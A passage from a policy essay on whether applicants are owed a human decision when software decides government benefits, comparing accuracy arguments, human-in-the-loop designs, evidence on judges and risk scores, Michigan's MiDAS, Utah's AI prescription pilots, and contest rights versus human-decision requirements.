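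The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The agency wrongly refuses 10 of the 130 qualified applicants with a physical impairment, or about 8 per cent, and 20 of the 60 with a mental illness, or 33 per cent. Huq points out that a system can almost never equalise all the common measures of error between groups at once. He treats this as a problem of equality, separate from accuracy, and notes that human decisions can be just as uneven.

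Calibration does not even guarantee that a score is useful. Since 190 of the 500 applicants qualify, software that gave everyone a 38 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish any applicant from another.

With a calibrated score, the agency can estimate how many people it will wrongly refuse. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing data-driven rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they can do. By that test, the agency should look more closely at the 300 low scorers before refusing them, because one in ten is a considerable chance of error and going without help to wash and eat is a serious harm.

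Huq's right would not clearly require this. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* distinguishes between appealing because the decision got your own facts wrong and appealing because the instrument is faulty. The essay endorses only the second complaint, and would rely on compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. Its example is MiDAS, a Michigan system that tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. About 85 per cent of the tags were false, and a competent audit should have caught that quickly. But if auditors found the disability agency's software well calibrated, the 30 people it wrongly refused would have no valid complaint under this right.

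Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that have an ethical component or offer nothing measurable to predict. This could keep them out of many decisions about the disability benefit, since "substantial help with daily life" is partly a judgment about how much hardship should count. In 2020 he saw no sign that machines could make ethical judgments. Language models now produce reasoned answers to ethical questions, so anyone who wants to keep this limit has to argue that people should not rely on those answers.

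### A better decision by human or machine

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese restates Huq's conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This is broader than Huq's proposal, which covers only machine decisions. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision, especially where officials give cases little attention or take years to decide them. He mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, which apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

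*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) uses disability benefits as one of its main examples. It cites a study of the fifteen most active judges in one office of the US Social Security Administration, who granted anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of claims. Unless these judges received very different cases, a claimant's income depended heavily on which judge heard the case. Coglianese suggests testing whether software would do better by having it decide the same randomly selected cases as the staff, with experts examining the disagreements.

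Coglianese worries, however, that an accurate automated government might be cold. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing her interests, the risk of error and the burden on the government. An agency could satisfy that test without anyone listening to her. He therefore proposes a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision. Someone would hear the applicant out and help her, while the software decided. This proposal resembles Sass's reply to Brand and has the same weakness if the listener cannot change anything.

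Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further by proposing a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. She thinks the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. Her precedent is aviation, where planes may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot. Lobel complains that lawmakers count the failures of AI without comparing them with human failures. She would compare AI and people on performance, how many people they can serve, how explainable their decisions are, how traceable their failures are, how likely they are to improve and who is liable for them.

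Her proposal is most convincing where the duty is to bring about a result. An airline owes its passengers a safe flight, but it doesn't owe them a pilot who deliberates about each of them. Lobel also cites a proposal to clear old criminal records automatically. This would serve people with a right to a clean record better than an official's attention would, because they would not have to apply.

Sentencing is different. COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and Lobel says the evidence shows that using such systems reduces racial bias overall. Susienka criticises COMPAS because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Both could be right if judges on their own are even more biased, but neither finding settles how long anyone should spend in prison.

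### Whether accuracy answers the claim

Brand, Tasioulas and Susienka think that an institution can owe people a human decision because of the relation between them. A lower error rate does not meet that obligation. A man who owes his friend an apology still owes it after a better writer sends one for him. If refusing a disability benefit is like apologising in this respect, the institution still owes the applicant a human decision, however good its software is.

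Huq's remarks on dignity concern how people feel, so they do not show that making such decisions is unlike apologising. They are a good reply to the claim that human decisions are more comfortable. Susienka could agree that an interview with a hurried official is unpleasant and still hold that somebody should take responsibility for the decision. She also thinks that handing such decisions to machines degrades the people who do it, because it weakens their capacity to take responsibility for one another. A claimant's relief at avoiding an official does not affect that argument. Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but he argues against one.

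Huq comes closer to addressing reciprocity between government and citizen when he discusses the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on letting her take part as a responsible equal. Huq replies mostly from American law, arguing, for example, that a defendant's right to choose her lawyer protects her choice of representative and not her personal participation. But existing law may fall short of what a government owes its citizens. Huq concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to Allan, since he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. He says only that he does not find the idea compelling.

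So Huq has not answered the argument from reciprocity, and his list of possible justifications omits Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that judge and judged should be able to change places. His criticisms still count against an agency that defends human decisions on grounds of reciprocity while its officials give applicants no real hearing.

### What quantification leaves out

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a different objection, doubting that anyone can simply measure which decisions are better. In their view, automation pushes institutions to base decisions on what they can count, which changes what the decisions are about. *U.S. News & World Report*, for example, ranks American law schools by a formula that many of them consider reductive and unfair. Similarly, a disability agency might record that an applicant can walk fifty metres but not that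 she then has to lie down for an hour. Software that perfectly matched the agency's records would seem accurate even though it misjudged her.

Solove and Matsumi also argue that "accurate" sometimes has no clear meaning. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long his sentence should be may not, because that depends on what punishment is for. Even predictions of reoffending are hard to check, since the sentence can affect whether he reoffends. They also see some merit in human inconsistency, because a biased official harms only some of the people who come before her, while a biased program can do the same harm to everyone it processes.

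Part of this criticism no longer applies to newer software. A language model can read a doctor's letter or the applicant's own account of her day, so an agency does not have to reduce her circumstances to numbers first. But somebody still has to test the software, and its error rate depends on what the testers count as the right answer.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that Huq and Coglianese both assume people know what a better decision would be. Yet people can know all the facts and still be unsure what they ought to do. An agency might know exactly how a man with dementia spends his day, for example, but be unable to decide whether reminding him to eat counts as "substantial help". More data will not settle the question. Cox objects to simply picking an answer and building it into the software, because the system may then be unable to take the remaining doubt into account.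 But Cox also argues that a human judge who responds rationally to such doubt will often be unable to give the kind of explanation that people demand from machines.

### Four more wrongful refusals

The trade-off between accuracy and a human decision is clearest when nobody disputes the right answers. Suppose that 100 people plainly qualify for the disability benefit. Software would wrongly refuse 2 of them, and officials would wrongly refuse those 2 and 4 others. If the agency uses officials, these four people go without money they would have received if it had used the software. All sides can agree that the agency still owes them the benefit. They disagree about whether it also wronged them by leaving the decision to officials.

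Lobel would say it did, because the software performs better, so the agency had a duty to use it and the four could have demanded that it do so. Coglianese would largely agree, unless officials did better in some other important respect, and would add that somebody should have listened to the four.

Huq's answer is less definite. He holds that a mistake does not by itself wrong anyone, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. A system that makes three times as many mistakes as the available alternative looks flawed. But the right he proposes concerns the quality of machine decisions, and he does not say that an agency without a machine must get one. The four would have a strong argument for changing the policy, but it is unclear whether they would have a right to the software's decision.

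Solove and Matsumi would ask who established that the 100 people qualified, and whether the test left out anything that officials consider. If both questions had satisfactory answers, their objection would be much weaker here, since they accept that algorithms could lead to better outcomes.

On Brand's view, the agency owed every applicant a human decision and provided it. It owes the four a correction, but they cannot complain that officials made the decision. On his broadest view, the agency would have wronged all 100 applicants, including the 98 it paid, if it had used the software. Susienka could also defend using officials, but she leaves the scope of the right to public deliberation, and the public might decide that four people in every hundred is too many. Tasioulas would weigh the loss against the value of having someone answer for each decision, so he would owe the four an explanation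 of why that value was worth the money they lost.

Brand's answer is consistent, but it would leave more people without help in a larger programme. Among 50,000 qualified applicants, 2,000 would go without help so that everyone could have a human decision, whether or not they wanted one.

The narrowed claim-right trigger avoids much of this conflict because it lets software pay people but not refuse them. Suppose another 100 people apply who do not qualify, and software and officials would each wrongly pay 10 of them. The table compares three ways of handling all 200 applications. In the last row, officials review only the applications the software would refuse, and wrongly pay unqualified applicants at their usual rate of 10%.

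| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Files officials read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software decides everything | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Officials decide everything | 6 | 10 | 200 |
| Software pays, and officials decide the rest | At most 2 | About 19 | 92 |

In the last arrangement, wrongful refusals cannot rise above 2, because officials never see the files of the people the software pays. The payments would still be objectionable under Brand's broadest view, but few of the people who received them would object.

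The arrangement leads to nine more wrongful payments and requires officials to read 92 files. Huq is right that wrongful payments matter, though they do little direct harm to other applicants when everyone who qualifies is entitled to payment. Where people compete for places, as in social housing, accuracy and a human decision conflict again. If officials simply confirm the software's conclusions, the arrangement also doesn't help the two people whom the software would wrongly refuse.

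## Whether the human in the process makes the decision

An official who confirms software's refusal of a disability benefit may not have made the decision. She has made it if she considered the grounds for refusal herself and the agency would have paid the applicant if she had disagreed with the software.

People who call for human decisions are often vague about whether the human must make the decision. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in February 2026 that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). In an earlier lecture, which the Law Gazette reported, he proposed a fundamental right to human oversight of decisions that need empathy or emotional intelligence. A judge could be central to a decision, or oversee it, without making it.

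An agency's records do not always show whether an official made the decision. Suppose two officials each receive 100 refusals drafted by software and sign 97. Their signature counts would be the same even if one read every file and agreed with most of the drafts, while the other read only the three that looked odd.

### Three ways to involve a person

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how much a person can affect what the machine computes. It uses the idea of an oracle machine, an abstract computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if the machine could produce different results depending on the answer. Stopping the machine does not count as a result.

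| Set-up | Real queries | Planning a car journey | Deciding a benefit claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the machine | The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it | An official releases or blocks a drafted refusal |
| Endpoint action | One, and the person's answer is the result | The driver chooses among several routes | An official sees a score and grants or refuses the claim |
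| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The planner keeps asking about the trip and may end by suggesting the train | An official and the software go back and forth over the evidence |

A system's design can make a person seem more involved than they are. In the SCHUFA case, a lender's employee took the last step, which looks like an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues classify it as trivial monitoring because the employee considered only the credit score, which a machine could easily have done. They also note that a system could collect a person's genuine judgment and then not use it.

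Trivial monitoring cannot satisfy any of the arguments from reciprocity. An official who can only block a refusal may protect the applicant from a mistake, but she cannot grant the benefit, and nobody has weighed the case for granting it. An endpoint action can satisfy those arguments if the official has the file as well as the score, and enough time to read it. British law applies much the same test to decide whether human involvement is meaningful.

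Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, which gives people more chances to catch errors and apply their own values. But the number of exchanges between a person and a system doesn't reliably show who decides. Australia's NDIS interviewers seem to qualify as fully involved if they can keep requesting new assessments, but they cannot amend the plan. A judge who reads one risk report and then passes sentence makes the whole decision after a single exchange.

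Greater involvement also makes it harder to assign responsibility when something goes wrong, according to Chiodo and colleagues, because the more a person and a machine respond to each other, the harder it is to trace what each contributed. This is a serious problem after an accident, but less so for answerability as Tasioulas understands it, because a judge who adopts a reason must defend it no matter where it came from.

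### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the person may similarly shield the system and the company behind it from scrutiny.

Chiodo and colleagues describe a case from March 2018 in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its software detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software had no category for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before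 the collision, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

The employee was partly to blame, having looked down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But few people can watch a machine work well for long periods and stay ready to intervene within a second. The employee alone faced criminal liability, although investigators had criticised Uber's safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to be cautious about holding the human solely liable in such cases.

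An official who signs drafts all day runs a similar risk. If her agency gives her 200 refusals a day to sign and one turns out to be unlawful, the agency can blame her because she signed it. If the agency met a human decision-maker requirement this way, the applicant would have someone to blame, but still nobody would have considered the claim.

### Judges who see a risk score

Automation bias may lead people to approve what a machine recommends without considering other information. Critics often expect judges to do this when they see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research, most of it American, and found little sign that judges do this.

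The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool for judges, the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates a score from nine factors. In the trial, which had a sample of 1,891, judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Judges may have reached many of the same decisions unaided, so the 70 per cent figure is not by itself evidence of deference.

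Judges in two studies exercised discretion when an algorithm advised them, though not all of them used it well. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. Judges there often departed from its advice, for example to be lenient with young defendants, but they also gave black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. The second study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm they overruled. These judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predict misconduct poorly.

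*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) examines an algorithmic sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a non-thing". After years of public criticism, the state had reduced what judges saw to the words "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else. Pruss attributes the judges' indifference to this change, local customs about pre-sentence reports and poor communication, rather than a general distrust of algorithms. The judges certainly made their own decisions, but the state, which had hoped for better sentences, gained little from giving them the tool.

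These tools produced a number or a label, but a language model can write the whole decision, with reasons, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals. A busy person may find it easier to adopt a good draft than to act on a number. *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026) describes a 2024 Harvard Business School experiment with 228 evaluators. Those who received AI recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with them than a control group, and written rationales added another 5 points.

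Pan concludes that better explanations made oversight worse, but this follows only if the extra agreement they produced was with bad advice. The result is still a problem for Brand and Nannini, who rely on explanations to make a person decide rather than merely approve. Although explanations may help an official judge a recommendation, they may also persuade her to stop judging it.

An official's skill may decline as well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that practice keeps people competent to oversee AI, and that AI now does the work that used to provide that practice. An official who has not assessed a claim from scratch for three years may miss an error she would once have spotted.

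AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, make the overseer's job harder still. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. They examine three practices, auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it. A person could do any of these without making the individual choices that affect someone else.

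### Language models and judges on the same cases

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with judges by giving it an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The experimenters had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction.

GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when precedent favoured the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Sympathy seemed to affect the judges' decisions, but none mentioned it in their written reasons, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. So people who make a decision themselves do not always state the reasons that influenced them.

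Posner and Saran reran the experiment with newer models, and in 12 of the 14 reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. They take this as a sign that the models judge less well than professionals, since few people would prefer students as judges. But the students may have applied precedent better while lacking other skills that judges need.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5, one of the most advanced models at the time, to repeat an experiment first run on 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident in which a passenger had suffered losses of $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. Some judges had to follow Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which selects the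 law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so in 52 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. Posner and Saran caution that South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, and that judges may depart from the formal law in pursuit of justice. That defence is weaker for Wyoming's rule, and sympathy for either party did not explain the judges' choices.

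These experiments tested people and models separately, so they do not show what a judge would do with a model's draft. But if the judges in the accident case had reviewed GPT-5's answers and changed them whenever they disagreed, most of their changes would have been errors by the experimenters' definition. This challenges the argument for human review on the grounds that people catch machines' mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can accept it, because they value human judgment even when it is less accurate.

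A legislature could prevent such errors by requiring the judge to follow the model. Discussing bail, Posner and Saran observe that the result would be "hardly a decision at all". The judge would still sign the order, but her presence could not support an argument from reciprocity.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a much larger comparison. Its MiDAS system decided some cases of suspected unemployment fraud itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later reviewed all the findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the following results.

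| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts, including an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give an error rate of 93 per cent for the automated findings. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

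Human involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the cases they received may have contained better evidence of fraud. An error rate of 44 per cent is also very high for findings that somebody had supposedly checked. In a recent year, judges had reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions on appeal, but people who appeal often have good grounds and bring new facts, whereas the claimants in these checked cases had not appealed.

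The reasons for the reversals help explain why the investigators missed so much. Partway through the review, the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 per cent of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter. A man who worked in January and lost his job in February would appear to have earned wages in March while claiming benefits. An investigator who followed this practice would repeat the computer's mistake even if she read the file carefully.

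In another 15 per cent of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. An investigator with the time and willingness to contact the claimant might have prevented some of the false findings.

In most of the final reversals, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch in wage records cannot show intent, so a person had to judge it. Since August 2015, the agency has let only trained staff make fraud findings. The people it had wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

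### Committing in advance to defer

If people often overrule good advice, one response is to stop them from doing so. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice just when they would benefit most from following it. Himmelreich argues that decision-makers who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. If they don't, Himmelreich adds, others may make that commitment for them.

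Research on bail gives this some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. A later analysis of the same data estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where these mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how one weighed jailing people unnecessarily against releasing people who go on to offend. This favours deferring to an algorithm in selected cases, which is enough to support Himmelreich's position because he wants humans out of the loop only in some situations.

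A judge who commits in advance to following the software still makes a decision, but only about a type of case. If a defendant asks why he is going to prison, she can say that she resolved last year to follow the software, which explains what she did but doesn't give him a reason for his sentence. Odysseus was protecting himself and his crew, whereas the judge's commitment puts at risk a defendant who never agreed to it. He might well agree if the software were clearly more accurate, but Susienka would say that even then nobody had endorsed the judgment in his particular case.

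The proposal is harder to reconcile with a human decision when someone other than the judge makes the commitment to follow the software. If a court's managers forbid judges to depart from it, the judges only sign its decisions and may take the blame for its mistakes. Removing the human, as Himmelreich suggests, is at least more honest than keeping one whose signature doesn't affect the decision.

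In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, the legal scholar Goldenfein criticises the kind of research on which such proposals depend. He accepts that studies consistently find no improvement from human oversight, but objects that they draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments and simulations. The law uses overseers as final decision-makers, as operators of a system or as an input to a company's supply chain. A finding about one role may not apply to another, because watching a hundred automated decisions on a screen is a different job from being the official who must decide one claim.

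This is a fair criticism of laboratory studies in which volunteers predict reoffending from short descriptions. In one of them, algorithmic advice changed participants' predictions in only 7 per cent of cases, which reveals little about how a judge would respond to such advice with a defendant in front of her. The criticism also applies to Posner and Saran's comparisons, since the judges in the accident case had 50 minutes and no real litigants. It applies much less to the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the interviews in Pennsylvania or the review in Michigan, although each concerns a single system in one place.

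### Whether a signature makes a decision seem fairer

People may find decisions fairer when a human is involved, even if that involvement does little for accuracy. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this with 4,250 participants who were representative of the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three refusals by public bodies and rated the fairness of each on a seven-point scale. The public bodies refused an asylum seeker's request to move near his sister, a mother's request for a nursery place for her daughter, and a student's application to a master's course.

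Some participants saw letters in which a signature was the only indication that a human had made the decision, and others saw letters that said the process was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, some only mentioned the applicable regulations, and some set out the general rule. The most informative letters explained either why the applicant had failed or what would have led to a different result.

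Participants rated human decisions as fairer on average, whether or not the letters gave individual reasons. The gap was at least 0.47 points without individual reasons and about 0.2 points with them. When reasons were given, the difference was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker and the student, but it remained so for the nursery place. Giving individual reasons affected the ratings more than having a human decide. By the study's estimates, an automated refusal that explained the applicant's case scored more than half a point higher than a human refusal that gave no individual reasons.

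The participants never learned whether the person who signed had read the application, so the study measured how people respond to the appearance of a human decision. An agency could use the results to make its letters seem fairer by adding a signature and a paragraph about the applicant, even if no official had opened the file. If Metikoš and van Domselaar are right about procedural sedatives, such a letter would be a good example.

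All three stories also ended in refusal. The five studies in *For me or against me?* examine how reactions to algorithmic and human decisions depend on whether the outcome favours the person, so the gap may be different for someone who gets the nursery place. In any case, perceived fairness gives officials a reason to explain their decisions, but it cannot show that an applicant has received the human judgment that Brand or Susienka thinks she is owed.

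### When Utah's doctors stop deciding

Utah is testing how far a human can withdraw from a decision. In October 2026, it approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, with physicians' involvement decreasing in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the software issues them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

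During the first stage, the physician makes the decision if she looks at the patient's history and would refuse an unsuitable prescription. If she only glances at the software's choice, she is monitoring the software. From the 101st patient on, the prescription takes effect before any physician has seen it, so the software makes the decision. A physician still forms a view of each patient's case afterward and can correct a mistake. After the 500th patient, this is true only for patients in the sample.

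The early approvals also test whether the software can work alone. If the physician approves 99 of the first 100 prescriptions, the software may be very good, or she may have trusted it too readily. Regulators could tell the difference by having her write her own prescription for at least some patients before she sees the software's.

An earlier Utah pilot lets software from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which about 10 per cent go to a random safety review. About nine in ten later renewals therefore never reach a physician through that review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes renewals as routine, guideline-based administrative work.

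Many doctors disagree. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such schemes make human review "episodic rather than continuous". By October the state had nevertheless added three more pilots, including the one for acne and another for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

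The state and the board disagree about what a renewal involves. Checking that a patient has taken the same dose for years without problems is close to processing a form. Deciding whether the drug is still right for her takes judgment, which the board believes a physician must exercise.

Nolla may have to compensate a patient harmed by its acne software, even if no doctor chose her treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, says that the state does not endorse Nolla's use of AI. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies from the company under any law that the agreement has not waived.

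That may be enough for acne cream, since the patient asked for the treatment and can usually see a doctor instead. A disability agency that applied Utah's schedule to refusals would deprive people of something more important. Its officials would stop making the decisions at the 101st applicant, and after the 500th, most people it refused would have to appeal before anyone considered their case.

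## A duty on institutions compared with a right held by individuals

The kind of rule that protects an applicant determines whether she has to appeal before a person considers her case. A human decision-maker requirement obliges the agency to have an official make every refusal, while a right to contest a machine's decision, or to opt out of one, obliges it to involve an official only if she asks. The table compares these rules for the disability benefit. It leaves out a right to exclude machines because respecting that right would require an agency to do much the same as the human decision-maker requirement does.

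| Question | Human decision-maker requirement | Right to contest or opt out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act first? | The agency | The applicant |
| Must she know about the software? | No | Yes, and she must ask in time |
| Can she give it up? | Only if the rule says so | Yes, by not asking |
| Who can enforce it? | A regulator, and the applicant if the law lets her sue | The applicant, and usually a regulator |
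| What is the remedy? | A fresh decision, and perhaps a fine | A human review, or a human decision from the start |
| What does it cost? | An official's time for every refusal | An official's time for every request, and a notice to everyone |
| Does it need new law? | Not where the law already makes an official consider the case | Usually, except in places such as the EU that already have it |

Most of these differences follow from who has to act first. A rule that the applicant must invoke costs less and lets her choose whether to use it, but it protects her only if she does.

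### From the first score to the appeal

Suppose she applies on 1 March, and the software misses a letter from her second doctor that shows she qualifies. The software still takes a week and an official still takes four months.

Under the requirement, the low score has no legal effect. Her file goes into an official's queue, and she hears nothing until July. If the official reads the letter, the agency pays her, and she may never learn how close the software came to refusing her. If the official refuses her, she can appeal to a tribunal, which can examine a named person's reasons.

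Under a right to contest, she receives the refusal on 8 March. If she asks for a review the same day, an official may get to her file well before July. She would then be better off than under the requirement, but only because most of the other people the software refused will not have asked for a review. If she misses the deadline, the refusal stands and nobody reads the letter.

The form of the review also matters. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes several possible outcomes of contesting a decision under the GDPR. An official might decide the case afresh without the software. But if people can use the right to contest separately from the right to human intervention, the agency might issue another automated decision, which the applicant could contest again. The applicant does not need to understand the score if an official starts afresh, because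 the official can ignore it, but she has to work out what the software got wrong if the agency reruns it.

*Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) treats a challenge as a request to verify that the system followed its formal specification. This check would help her if the specification required the software to read every letter. It would not help someone who met the criteria in the statute but whom the software refused as its designers intended.

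The requirement can also fail before the official sees the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a model predicts, a planner recommends, a human adopts the recommendation and a tool carries it out. The law assigns liability at the point of "decisive reliance" and does not address the stages before and after it. In the benefits office, that point is the official's decision. If an earlier program summarised the file and left out the second doctor's letter, she could conscientiously weigh everything in front of her and still refuse someone who qualifies. The requirement therefore has to cover what the official sees as well as what she decides.

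No good figures exist for how much staff time either rule would take, but an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the software would refuse 1,000 people a benefit, 100 of them wrongly, and an official needs an hour to read a file. Under the individual right, if 30 people contest their refusals, officials spend 30 hours and correct at most 30 mistakes. Under the requirement, officials read all 1,000 files, which takes 1,000 hours. If they catch 60 of the 100 mistakes, each correction takes an average of nearly 17 hours.

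The right corrects each mistake far more cheaply, but it leaves at least 70 people without money the agency owes them. The requirement would leave more than 70 people unpaid only if officials caught fewer than 30 of the mistakes, which could happen if they approved most refusals by default.

Either rule also creates legal work. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to British data protection law, advises organisations that make automated decisions to keep track of the new Act, the regulator's guidance and court rulings, because the law on human review is still changing.

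### People whom each rule misses

An individual right doesn't help an applicant who never learns that software refused her. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to information about automated decisions, as *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes, but an agency might put that information in a privacy notice that she scrolled past when she applied. A requirement that a human decide protects her even if she doesn't know about it. But if the agency breaks it, her refusal letter may look like any other, and she won't know to complain.

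People who receive too little are also easy to miss, because they may never think of contesting the award. Someone who gets half the home care they need, for example, may be relieved to get any. If the requirement lets software grant claims only in full, an official has to decide this person's claim.

The requirement is worse for someone who prefers the machine. Susienka does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge if, for example, they have experienced a pattern of biased treatment in a country that applies its laws unequally. The requirement would send them back to officials they have reason to distrust, whereas a right to contest would let them accept the software's answer without ever meeting an official. Coglianese suggests in The Regulatory Review that people who prefer the machine may become more common. A requirement that nobody could waive might then impose a preference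 that most applicants no longer had.

Neither rule helps a woman who fills in the agency's online eligibility checker, reads that she is unlikely to qualify, and never applies. The agency has made no decision about her, so an official has no decision to make or review.

### Trading a human decision for speed

If Brand is right, an applicant's consent cannot make a machine capable of owing her anything. Brand derived a categorical ban on autonomous weapons from this kind of reasoning, and a categorical rule for benefits would not allow waivers. But people can usually release others from duties, as a lender does by forgiving a debt. The applicant may turn down the whole benefit, so it would be odd if she could not turn down an official's attention to it. Brand could answer that the software still cannot perform the duty, but once the applicant has released the agency, there is no duty left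 to perform.

A better reason to limit waivers is Susienka's worry that automation weakens people's sense of responsibility for one another, because one applicant cannot consent to that effect for everyone else. But Susienka is willing to make concessions to people who want a machine to decide, and an occasional waiver would hardly change how a society sees itself.

In practice, people may give up their right to a human decision too easily. Huq interprets the American right to a jury trial as one kind of right to a human decision, and sets aside how common plea bargaining is. But plea bargaining shows what can happen when people are allowed to trade a right away, since defendants routinely give up their trial for a lighter punishment. A claimant who cannot pay her rent would also find it hard to wait four months for a human decision.

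Huq cites similar findings from research on privacy. People value their privacy differently when they are offered money for it than when they are asked to pay to keep it, and they accept small immediate rewards in return for lasting losses. He can imagine private companies routinely collecting consent to automated decisions, but thinks welfare agencies are different. If a benefits agency could collect such consent, it might add a button to its form that said "Get your decision in seven days", and most applicants would probably press it.

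The agency could offer most of the speed without asking anyone to give up anything. Within a week, its software could pay the people it would approve and tell the others that a refusal is likely. An official would still decide those remaining cases, but meanwhile the applicants could send more evidence or look for other help. Some might want a final refusal immediately, for example to start an appeal. The agency could let them waive the official's decision then, when they would at least know what they were giving up.

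### Who notices a breach

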